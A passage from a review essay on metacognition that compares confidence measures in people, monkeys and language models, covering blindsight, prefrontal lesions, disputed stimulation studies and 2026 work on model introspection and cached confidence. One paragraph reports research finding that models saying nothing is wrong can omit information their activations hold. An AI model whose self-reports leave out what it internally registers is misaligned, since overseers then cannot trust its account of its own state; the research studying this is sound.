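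That result alone means little, because neither option described a manipulated prompt. The stronger test added a third option describing one. Llama still performed near chance, mostly choosing "injection", while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". These models' reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. But failing to identify the source doesn't rule out self-monitoring, since a system could represent its own state without knowing what caused it, as Singh and colleagues point out. They also couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because those models' activations are not available outside Anthropic.

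Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent responses. It was much worse at naming the concept, and 74.8 per cent of its wrong guesses were "apple". At many layers, the models were just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they had. At one of the better layers, Qwen still sometimes agreed that it felt as though it had hands, but less often than it reported an injection.

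Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. They think the model does detect that something is odd, then makes up the details. But *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found some sensitivity to content in a smaller Qwen model. Adding a document to the prompt that argued for AI introspection raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false alarms. The model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that steering can make a word more likely without the model recognising the injected concept.

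The best evidence that models don't merely become more inclined to say "yes" comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), in which Macar and colleagues studied the internal features of Gemma 3 27B. They found that many features respond to injections and together suppress later features that produce a default "no". Different features respond to different concepts, so the effect doesn't come from a single "yes" direction. This mechanism develops mainly when developers train the model on preferred and rejected answers, and it is largely distinct from the mechanism that names the concept. But it still looks like an anomaly detector, so whether it meets the second condition remains open.

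Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models could not reliably detect when their runs had been altered, with an AUROC of about 0.5007. The information was available, because probes could find it in the activations and a model that Ferrara trained for the task detected the changes almost perfectly. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The largest of these models was far smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Ferrara's results do suggest that when a model says nothing is wrong, it can leave out information that its activations contain.

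### Delegating the hard questions

Noticing an injected concept is very different from judging whether an answer is right. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested the ability to judge answers without asking for a self-report, using a design based on the animal experiments. In the Delegate Game, a language model could answer each question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate, and the goal was to get as many right as possible as a team. Earlier questions in the prompt showed how good the teammate was. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions and could therefore check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong.

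Seventeen models from 2024 and 2025 played the game with science and general-knowledge questions. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length, the correlation between a model's earlier accuracy and its decision to answer was at most 0.3, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the remaining variation. The correlation was higher, at nearly 0.5 for the best model, when Ackerman replaced accuracy with how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. Newer models generally did better.

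The signs of difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as these internal measures, but models sometimes used them wrongly. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

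Response competition might also explain this, because the model's candidate answers could compete with the token for delegating. Ackerman found that models could still succeed when they only had to choose between "answer" and "delegate". *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the project, found that models tended to be over- or underconfident in much the same way when they had no teammate and could simply pass.

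In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. A model that could work out its earlier answer should always avoid it. Many models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the answer had been lost, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible improvement. Models that did well in this game did not always do well at delegating, so knowing whether one can answer and knowing what one would answer may be separate abilities.

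The Delegate Game is good evidence that some models use internal information about their confidence. But the spread of a model's answer probabilities is a first-order signal, and a model that acts on it is doing what the monkey does in Carruthers's account. To meet Song and colleagues' standard, the model's decisions would also have to predict its errors better than an outside model could with the same amount of computation.

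### Evidence that would satisfy a sceptic

Singh and colleagues describe properties that would count as stronger evidence of second-order computation, but they don't offer a direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. If researchers find a signal in a language model that seems to mean "this answer is probably wrong", it should predict errors better than a classifier that sees only the question, and better than another model that uses a similar amount of computation and sees both the question and the answer. It should also work for different kinds of error, such as a misremembered date and a slip in arithmetic.

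The rest of the network should use the signal as information about the network's own processing, for example to hedge or withhold an answer. The signal should also vary independently of the cues that usually accompany it. It should be strong when the model gets a familiar-looking question wrong and weak when it gets an unfamiliar one right, whereas a signal that tracked only unfamiliarity would do the opposite.

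Many users don't need some of this evidence, because a signal that reliably catches errors nothing else catches as easily is useful whether or not it represents the model's own thinking. The sceptic also wants to know how the signal works, and one way to find out is to disrupt it. If confidence comes straight from the signal that produces the answer, damaging that signal should harm both confidence and accuracy. At least part of the evaluation must be separate from the process that produces the answer if researchers can disrupt confidence without making the answers less accurate.

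## Can self-evaluation fail while performance survives?

A person who chooses well but can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones is hard to explain with the first-order model, in which one signal determines both choice and confidence. Supporters of the model reply that extra noise may enter after the choice, while the brain turns the signal into a confidence rating. To judge how much this noise could explain, researchers need to measure how much of the information behind a choice also reaches the rating.

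### Equal accuracy, unequal insight

Suppose Ann and Ben both judge whether dots are moving left or right. Each answers "right" to 84 per cent of the rightward displays and 16 per cent of the leftward ones, so each has a d′ of 2. After every answer, they say whether they are sure.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 84% |
| "Sure" after a correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| "Sure" after an error | 14% | 36% |
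| d′ | 2 | 2 |
| meta-d′ | 2 | 1 |
| meta-d′/d′ | 1 | 0.5 |

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings. The ideal observer bases confidence on exactly the reading, x, that determined the choice.

With a d′ of 2, the readings average +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with σ = 1. Suppose the ideal observer is sure whenever |x| is above 1. When the dots move right, x is above 0 on 84 per cent of trials and above 1 on 50 per cent, so the observer is sure of 0.50/0.84, or 59 per cent, of the correct answers. On the same trials, x is below 0 on 16 per cent and below −1 on 2.3 per cent, so the observer is sure of 14 per cent of the errors. Ann's ratings match these figures, so her meta-d′ is 2 and her ratio is 1.

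Ben is sure of too many errors to match an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, whatever the cutoff. But an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 and a cutoff of about 0.73 would be sure of 59 per cent of correct answers and 36 per cent of errors, just as Ben is. Ben's meta-d′ is therefore 1. (With more than two levels of confidence, software searches for the meta-d′ that best fits all the ratings together.)

That weaker ideal observer would answer only 69 per cent of trials correctly. If a real person, Cara, performed the same way, her AUROC would be 0.62, the same as Ben's, but her ratio would be 1 because her ratings make full use of a poor signal. Ben has a good signal but loses much of it before he gives his ratings, a difference that AUROC alone doesn't show.

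Noise added after the choice could explain Ben's ratings. Suppose he chooses using x, and his brain then adds new noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, before he rates his confidence. His accuracy stays at 84 per cent because he has already chosen. If he is still sure of 59 per cent of his correct answers, he will now be sure of about 34 per cent of his errors, which gives a ratio of 0.53.

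A low ratio therefore rules out only the strictest first-order model, in which confidence comes from the decision signal with no information lost. Fleming and Daw classify a noisy readout as a second-order case because the confidence signal then differs from the decision signal. But as noted earlier, a noisy copy of the decision signal can never reveal an error. The rest of the evidence mainly helps determine whether anything more than a noisy copy is needed.

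The ratio also has weaknesses. The standard calculation assumes a choice between two options and bell-shaped noise with the same spread for both. Researchers long thought the ratio did not depend on skill at the task or on a general tendency to give high ratings. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) cites recent work that challenges this, but notes that a comparison of the available measures still found the ratio a good default.

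Extreme rates cause a more practical problem. Going from 50 to 54 per cent changes z by only 0.10, but going from 95 to 99 per cent changes it by 0.68. If someone is sure of nearly everything, a handful of trials can have a large effect on their meta-d′.

### Betting on what one cannot see

Blindsight looks like the clearest case of performance without self-evaluation. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can respond to things there. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments with a patient, DB. When he tried to look at the place where a light had flashed, his eye movements matched its position only weakly, but when he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He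 could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested whether another patient, GY, knew when he was right. GY reports no vision on his right side, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*. After each judgement, he bet money on whether it was correct. The reasoning, according to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, is that if people answer better than chance but bet no differently on right answers than on wrong ones, they aren't aware that their answers are right.

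GY bet high after 48 per cent of his correct answers in the blind part of his visual field. Persaud and colleagues considered this no better than chance and concluded that he was unaware of being right. But we can't interpret this figure without knowing how often he bet high after errors. If he also did so after 48 per cent of his errors, his bets carried no information about whether he was right, but they carried a good deal if the rate after errors was only 20 per cent.

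People also bet low for reasons unrelated to awareness. Suppose a right answer wins the amount bet and a wrong answer loses it. Someone who cares equally about gains and losses should bet high whenever they think they are more likely right than wrong. Someone who feels the loss of a pound twice as strongly as the gain of one should bet high only when their confidence is above two-thirds. If their confidence were always 0.6, they would bet low every time, even if that confidence was well-founded.

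*Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* found that people differ considerably in how much they dislike losses, and that changing the size of the bet could make the same person look more or less aware. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) argues that the statistical test Persaud and colleagues used could not accommodate bets that were only partly independent of accuracy.

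Some patients who appear to have blindsight may have poor conscious vision rather than none. *Seeing without Seeing?* makes this case for a patient, GR, who rated what she saw on a four-point scale from "not seen" to "clear image" instead of answering yes or no. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* used the same scale with another patient, SL, who had appeared to have blindsight on a different measure. On the four-point scale, she did better than chance only when judging contrast, and then only when she reported some awareness rather than guessing. Her confidence evidently still tracked her performance.

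GY's case is harder to dismiss, but it is still consistent with a first-order model. If his confidence depends on a very noisy copy of the signal that guides his answers, his bets will barely track his accuracy. The same would happen if the visual pathways that still guide his answers didn't reach the part of the brain that judges them. We can't tell from his bets which explanation is right.

Part of the effect may come from caution. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* reports that GY tended to answer "no" when researchers asked whether a stimulus had appeared, and that this bias vanished when they told him to guess if unsure. Ko and Lau attribute the bias to impaired metacognition. Whatever its cause, some of GY's denials came from how much evidence he required before saying "yes", rather than from missing evidence.

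### Damage at the front of the brain

Fleming and colleagues avoided many of these problems in 2014 by using meta-d′ to compare groups of patients. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* compares seven people with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead, to 11 people with damage to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and 19 healthy people.

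Everyone did two tasks of 200 trials each. In the perception task, they decided which of two circles contained more dots, and the computer adjusted the difficulty to keep their accuracy similar. In the memory task, they studied lists of 50 words and then picked which word in each pair they had seen. They rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every answer.

| Group | Accuracy, perception | Ratio, perception | Ratio, memory |
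|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 65.9% | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 65.6% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 64.6% | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were just as accurate as the others and, on average, just as confident. But in the perception task, their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than healthy people's ratings did (p = 0.001). The difference from the temporal lobe patients was borderline (p = 0.059). In the memory task, the prefrontal patients' ratings were about as good as an ideal observer's.

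With only seven patients, the ratio of 0.46 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.64. The researchers tested the patients long after the damage, so other parts of the brain may have taken over judging memories. That could explain the normal memory ratings, but not the abnormal perception ratings.

A noisy readout fits the perception result well. Fleming and colleagues suggest that this part of the brain may help people keep their standards for "sure" and "unsure" steady across trials. If those standards drift, they affect the ratings much as added noise would. However, a single noisy readout for all decisions should have damaged the memory ratings too. The first-order account therefore needs at least partly separate readouts for perception and memory.

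Even within memory, one kind of self-judgement can fail while another survives. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* describes patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by alcohol abuse and poor nutrition. They were worse than other amnesic patients at predicting whether they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall, although their recognition memory was equally good. In another study, damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobe, impaired these predictions but not patients' confidence judgements about answers they had already given. The term "metacognition" may therefore cover several abilities that can fail separately.

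### A disputed stimulation experiment

Patients' brains differ from healthy ones in more than the damaged area, so experimenters would like to cause the same failure temporarily in healthy people. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues reported doing this by applying theta-burst stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top and side of the frontal lobes. This stimulation is a rapid series of magnetic pulses thought to dampen brain activity for several minutes.

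Twenty people saw a square and a diamond for 33 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that made the shapes hard to see. They reported which shape was on which side and whether they had seen them clearly. Software adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75 per cent. Compared with sham stimulation, real stimulation lowered meta-d′ by about 0.4 relative to d′. At 75 per cent accuracy, d′ is about 1.35, so a drop of this size would lower a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 to about 0.7.

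Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried twice to replicate the effect. They replaced the sham with real stimulation of the top of the head, so that people in both conditions would feel something. They also had people report confidence instead of clarity.

The first experiment tested 90 people in five groups, of whom 53 were analysed. Among the 12 who received the key stimulation, meta-d′ changed by 0.06 relative to the 12 controls, in the opposite direction to the original effect. The second experiment tested 27 people on up to three days, of whom 17 were analysed. Seven had a large change after prefrontal stimulation, but four of the seven improved. No one got worse after prefrontal stimulation and stayed the same after control stimulation.

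Bor and colleagues think that extreme rates explain the original result. They had excluded anyone whose hit or false-alarm rates were below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent, a rule that would also have excluded 13 of Rounis and colleagues' 20 participants. When they put their own excluded participants back into the first experiment, they also found a significant effect (p = 0.037). This effect came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group.

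Their exclusions also left only 12 people per group, which made a real effect easier to miss. Combining both experiments gave modest evidence against the effect Rounis and colleagues reported. The Bayes factor was 0.34, meaning the data were about three times more likely if the stimulation had no effect than if it had the reported one. Bor and colleagues also accept that stimulation within safe limits may be too weak to disturb metacognition.

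Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters criticised the design of the replication in *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*. Maniscalco was also an author of the original study. Bor's group defended its conclusions in *Response to Ruby et al*.

A larger test might have settled the dispute. *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (Martin, Lane and Hsu, 2022) was planned as a replication with 62 people, which a journal had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. The researchers withdrew it after the pandemic and the end of their funding left them with 20 participants.

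Other studies have found effects, but not always the same one. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* used theta-burst stimulation before people judged briefly shown faces, and concluded that the lateral prefrontal cortex does support metacognition. In *Distinguishing the roles of dorsolateral and anterior PFC in visual metacognition*, Shekhar applied pulses while people were forming their confidence judgments. Pulses to the dorsolateral area lowered confidence, while pulses to the anterior area improved metacognitive ability under some conditions.

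A first-order signal can easily explain the lower confidence, because the stimulation may simply have weakened the readout. The improvement in people's ratings is harder to explain, because if the anterior prefrontal cortex only reads the decision signal, disturbing that area should add noise and make the ratings worse. A first-order theorist would have to suppose that the area normally adds noise, or unhelpful information, which the pulses removed. The premotor stimulation described earlier affected confidence but not accuracy in two experiments. It is better evidence than the disputed 2010 result that, in healthy people, confidence can change without a change in accuracy.

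### Switching off brain areas in animals

Researchers can temporarily silence a small area of an animal's brain with a drug and compare the animal's behaviour with and without it. In 2014, Lak and colleagues did this to the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, which disrupted the rats' waiting for rewards but not the accuracy of their choices.

A noisy readout easily explains this, because the orbitofrontal cortex may receive only a copy of the decision signal, so silencing it degrades the copy but not the decision. The area might also use a confidence estimate made elsewhere to decide how long to wait for a reward, rather than estimate confidence itself.

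Komura and colleagues (2013) studied the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus strongly connected to visual areas of the cortex. Monkeys classified moving dots and could choose an "escape" option for a small but certain reward. When the researchers silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys chose the escape option more often but classified the dots just as accurately.

This result doesn't require noise. The observer in the example of Kiani and Shadlen's sure bet takes the bet when |x| is below 0.69, which happens on 33 per cent of trials if the average reading is 1. If silencing an area halved the signal that reaches the circuits responsible for the bet, the observer would take it whenever the original |x| was below 1.39, or on 64 per cent of trials. Halving a number doesn't change its sign, so the choices would stay the same. The observer's confidence would be too low, but it would still rank the answers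 in the same order. More frequent escapes are therefore weaker evidence of a separate evaluation than a fall in meta-d′ would be.

The monkey studies of memory are harder for the first-order account to explain. Miyamoto and colleagues (2017) used brain scans to find areas active when monkeys bet on their own memories, then silenced those areas. Silencing one prefrontal area impaired bets about items the monkeys had seen long before, while silencing another impaired bets about recent ones. In both cases the monkeys recognised the items as well as before. The first-order account again needs more than one readout, this time for memories of different ages.

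*Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) describes further work that linked areas nearer the front of the brain to "awareness of ignorance", such as knowing that an item is new. In the paper's own experiments, permanent lesions to the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' judgements of their own memory, but permanent lesions to the orbitofrontal cortex did not. That seems to conflict with the results from rats, though the tasks and species differ. If the orbitofrontal cortex is mainly involved in using confidence to decide how long to wait, a memory task without such a wait might not depend on it.

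The lesion and inactivation studies are good evidence that brains don't simply take confidence from the neurons that make the choice, but much weaker evidence that brains have a separate source of information about whether the choice was right. A better test would be to silence an area in animals that reliably detect their own errors and see whether only the error detection disappears. A noisy copy of the decision signal couldn't have provided that ability.

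### Ratios for language models

In March 2026, three studies applied the same kind of analysis to language models. Servajean and Servajean's study fits the analysis's assumptions best, because all its tasks had two possible answers. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it. In the same reply, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study used 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others, far more trials than a patient could complete.

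| Task | Model | d′ | AUROC | meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

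DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 when it judged sentiment to 0.57 when it looked for missing words, but its ratio, the share of the available information that its confidence reflected, hardly changed. It was much worse at finding missing words, so there was less information for its confidence to reflect. The drop in AUROC alone could therefore be mistaken for a collapse in self-monitoring. Mistral's ratio did fall, from 0.90 to 0.69, so its confidence also reflected less of what was available.

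Every ratio was reliably below 1, so none of these models' ratings matched an ideal observer's. A noisy copy of the decision signal is enough to explain all nine results, so the ratios are not evidence that the models had extra information about whether an answer was right. They don't rule it out either, because a noisy second-order evaluation can produce the same ratios.

Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two answers would have very serious consequences if wrong. GPT-5 gave the risky answer less readily in all three tasks, and the other models usually did the same. This behaviour is useful, but a model needs only a decision signal and a movable cutoff to produce it.

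### When the rating scale changes the ratio

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, varied the scale on which models report their confidence. They tested six recent models, plus an older one for some comparisons, on multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0 to 100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 per cent of its total. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68 per cent of its answers at 100, but only 79 per cent of those were correct.

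Every model had a higher ratio on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. For example, GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89. A 0–5 scale was worse than 0–20 for all of them. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69. Accuracy stayed about the same on the scales from 0–5 to 0–100.

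Self-evaluation appeared to get worse here while performance survived, even though nobody had damaged the model. The wording of the request had changed how the model turned whatever it had computed into a number. A low ratio for verbal confidence may therefore mean only that the model reports its confidence badly.

Dai and Wang's ratios need to be interpreted carefully, though, because they don't compare confidence with an independent measure of skill. The standard method calculates d′ from the choices and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. Dai and Wang calculated both from the ratings, by comparing how often the model gave high confidence to right and wrong answers.

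The cutoff for "high" confidence may also favour some scales. A rating counted as high if it was more than 90 per cent of the way up the scale, and the analysis was repeated at 95 per cent. Under the 90 per cent rule, only 5 counts as high on the 0–5 scale, but 19 and 20 both count on the 0–20 scale, and ten numbers count on the 0–100 scale. Some of the 0–20 scale's advantage could come from where the cutoff falls among the numbers that models tend to use.

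### Questions with no second option

Cacioli (2026) originally calculated ratios for open-ended quiz questions in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but withdrew them in a later version. A question such as "Who painted this?" has no equivalent of "left" and "right", so there is no d′ in the usual sense. If a researcher treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Their ratio is then close to 1 almost automatically, and any departure from 1 reflects the shape of the confidence distributions. The same objection applies to Dai and Wang's method.

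In the version of July 2026, Cacioli instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the confidence rating, and I is how much the rating reduces it. A score of 0 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that it shows with certainty whether each answer is right. Ann would score 0.13 and Ben 0.03. These scores seem low because Ann and Ben have only two possible ratings and an 84 per cent success rate leaves little uncertainty to remove.

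Cacioli tested four small open-weight models on 8,000 questions at seven sampling temperatures, for 224,000 trials in total, and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer. At a temperature of 1, the scores on one set of quiz questions ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, which was not trained to follow instructions. Gemma 2 was the most accurate of the four models and the base Llama 3 was the least accurate, but score and accuracy had no overall relation on a second set of questions.

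Subject matter made a large difference, and all four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology. Gemma's score was 0.08 there and 0.28 on popular culture. The pattern resembles that of the patients whose confidence failed for perception but not for memory. The comparison is loose, though, because the patients' ratios took account of their skill at each task, whereas Cacioli's measure adjusts only for the proportion of correct answers. A model may simply have a weaker signal about science, as Cara had about the dots.

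In practice, confidence can be used to decide which answers to withhold. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, Llama's accuracy rose from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent and Gemma's from 62.7 to 80.1. Gemma was still more accurate, but it gained less from withholding low-confidence answers.

Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate, but confidence stayed about equally informative in three of them, the reverse of the pattern in patients. Explaining this doesn't require a separate self-evaluation process, because a higher temperature makes the software pick unlikely words more often, and the low probabilities of those words can themselves indicate a possible error.

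Cacioli's revisions also show how much these results depend on marking the answers correctly. The original automatic marker missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers, often because the right name was inside a longer sentence. Correcting this removed the earlier finding that more accurate models had less informative confidence. The improved marker still mismarks some answers, more often for some models than for others, so small differences between models aren't reliable.

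The usual calculation of meta-d′ assumes that confidence follows bell-shaped curves with equal spreads for right and wrong answers, which fits language models only roughly. Cacioli found that confidence varied more among right answers in some models and more among wrong answers in others. Log-probability confidence comes directly from the process that produced the answer, so researchers can't tell from it alone whether a model also evaluates the answer separately. They have to look inside the network to find out.

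### Confidence and consciousness

Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a perception is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as having that perception. On these theories, blindsight may be perception without that representation, and a brain area that supports self-evaluation but not accuracy is a candidate for where the representation forms. This is why a small change in meta-d′ led to such a long dispute. But rating an answer as probably right is different from having a conscious experience of what the answer is about. The study of prefrontal patients notes that how clearly people see something can probably diverge from how confident they are, and some rival theories give the prefrontal cortex no essential role in conscious perception. All three models of confidence can also produce useful ratings without any assumption about experience. So GPT-5's ratio of 0.86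 shows that its ratings are informative, but we would need a further argument to conclude anything about whether it is conscious. Servajean and Servajean don't offer one, and they also leave open whether the models they tested are really monitoring themselves.

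## Does a language model evaluate its answer separately?

A March 2026 study of verbal confidence by Kumaran and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes two ways a language model could arrive at a confidence rating. In just-in-time computation, the model evaluates its answer only when someone asks for a rating, by looking back over the question and the answer. In cached retrieval, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it on request. If that stored evaluation contained more than the probabilities of the answer's words, it could be the separate evaluation signal in the second-order model.

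The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions in a few words. A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and instructions to pick one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The line break is the post-answer token, the first position after the answer. It comes before the request for a rating, so the activations there can't be a response to that request.

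### Tampering with the post-answer token

Kumaran and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that represents confidence. They averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated very high and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated very low. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction couldn't simply represent correctness. Steering the post-answer token along this direction raised Gemma's ratings, and steering it the opposite way lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. Steering also worked at the end of the prompt, where Gemma produces the rating, but only in later layers. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

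In the patching experiment, replacing the words of the answer with an average over other answers lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations at the post-answer token, in layer 25 alone, brought back about 24 per cent of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token brought back none.

Patching doesn't rule out a fresh evaluation, because activations at the post-answer token probably also carry information about the answer itself. Gemma might have recovered the answer from them and evaluated it again. The swap experiment addresses this by moving the post-answer activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts went beyond the disruption caused by swapping activations between two answers with similar ratings. Since the question and answer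 in the prompt hadn't changed, the activations must have carried something like a level of confidence that applies across questions.

Ablation, in which researchers replace a position's activations with an uninformative average, gave weaker results. It partly disrupted Gemma's ratings but had no effect on those of Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that reasons in writing before it answers, although patching and swapping did. Magistral's written reasoning also contained information about its confidence, especially at the end, so that information was still available to the network after ablation.

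The last experiment blocked attention, the mechanism by which one position in a transformer reads from another. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the results were:

| Blocked link | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt reading the question and answer | about 10%, no more than a control |
| End of the prompt reading the post-answer token | about 21% |
| Post-answer token reading the answer | about 20% |

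The link from the answer to the post-answer token mattered in layers 22 to 28, and the link from that token to the rating mattered in layers 30 to 36. We would expect this order if information from the answer reaches the rating through the post-answer token.

The results were less clear with the full prompt, which had more than a hundred tokens of instructions. Blocking every later position from reading the answer changed 70 per cent of the ratings. Blocking every later position except the post-answer token changed 40 per cent. The post-answer token therefore relays much of the information, but positions within the instructions evidently read the answer too, and some of that may be just-in-time evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one, which seems about right.

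### More than the probability of the words

The second-order claim also depends on what the stored signal contains. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, their lowest value and their spread. Together, the six measures explained 10 per cent of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the post-answer token explained a further 38 per cent.

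That figure comes from layer 40, well above the layers where steering and patching had the most effect, so the rating may not use everything the probe found there. In the same study, probes could read confidence from positions where tampering had no effect.

They also tried steering, patching and ablation at the position just before the answer, from which the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. None of these affected the rating. They argue that the rating should have changed if it were a readout of the signal that chose the answer. But the answer was already in the prompt, so later positions could still compare it with the question. The result shows that the rating doesn't come from that position, but not that it draws on different information.

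A probe at the same position explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the ratings, twice as much as the log-probabilities did. The state that produces an answer therefore holds more information about confidence than the probabilities of the chosen words. An answer with a probability of 0.4 has a serious rival if another answer has 0.39, but not if the remaining probability is spread over hundreds of answers. The six summaries can't distinguish these cases. Some of the 38 per cent may be first-order information that log-probabilities leave out.

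### Checking and correcting an answer

A signal that can disagree with the answer should help a model catch its mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, an April 2026 study that Kumaran also led, tested this in three steps. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then received each question with its answer and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it received the question, the answer and its verdict, and answered again. The researchers used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling couldn't explain a changed answer.

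Gemma confirmed 98 per cent of its correct answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Its d′ was 1.67, counting confirmed correct answers as hits and confirmed wrong answers as false alarms. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong, so a rejection was useful evidence of an error. Confirmation added little information, since about 82 per cent of confirmed answers were correct, compared with 75.5 per cent of all first answers.

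Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent on the second attempt, but error detection may not explain the whole gain. Gemma changed nearly every wrong answer it had rejected, but it also changed 27 per cent of the wrong answers it had just confirmed. These confirmed answers made up well over a third of all the wrong answers it changed. The first prompt had also forbidden any reasoning, whereas the second answers often included some. Part of the gain could come from this reasoning, or just from being asked again.

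Gemma's verdicts on its own answers are better evidence. Among wrong answers, log-probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), while verbal confidence predicted this fairly well (0.74) and a probe at the post-answer token predicted it far better (0.96). The probe used activations from before the instruction to check the answer, so the verdict was largely determined before Gemma reached that instruction.

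About a third of the wrong answers that Gemma changed became correct. Neither its confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which ones, and combining them with log-probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.475, about chance. The probe's AUROC was 0.61. The researchers stress this finding most because it suggests that the network holds information about whether it can fix an error, and that its outputs don't convey this information.

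At 0.61, the probe ranks about four in ten pairs in the wrong order. A classifier given only the wording and length of the question and answer reached 0.585 at predicting correct second answers, though perhaps on a different set of questions. The probe did better elsewhere, with 0.68 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.86 when Gemma judged how two sentences were logically related. But a probe trained to predict successful corrections on trivia was close to chance on the sentence task, and vice versa, so the probes don't detect a general signal that the model can correct its answer.

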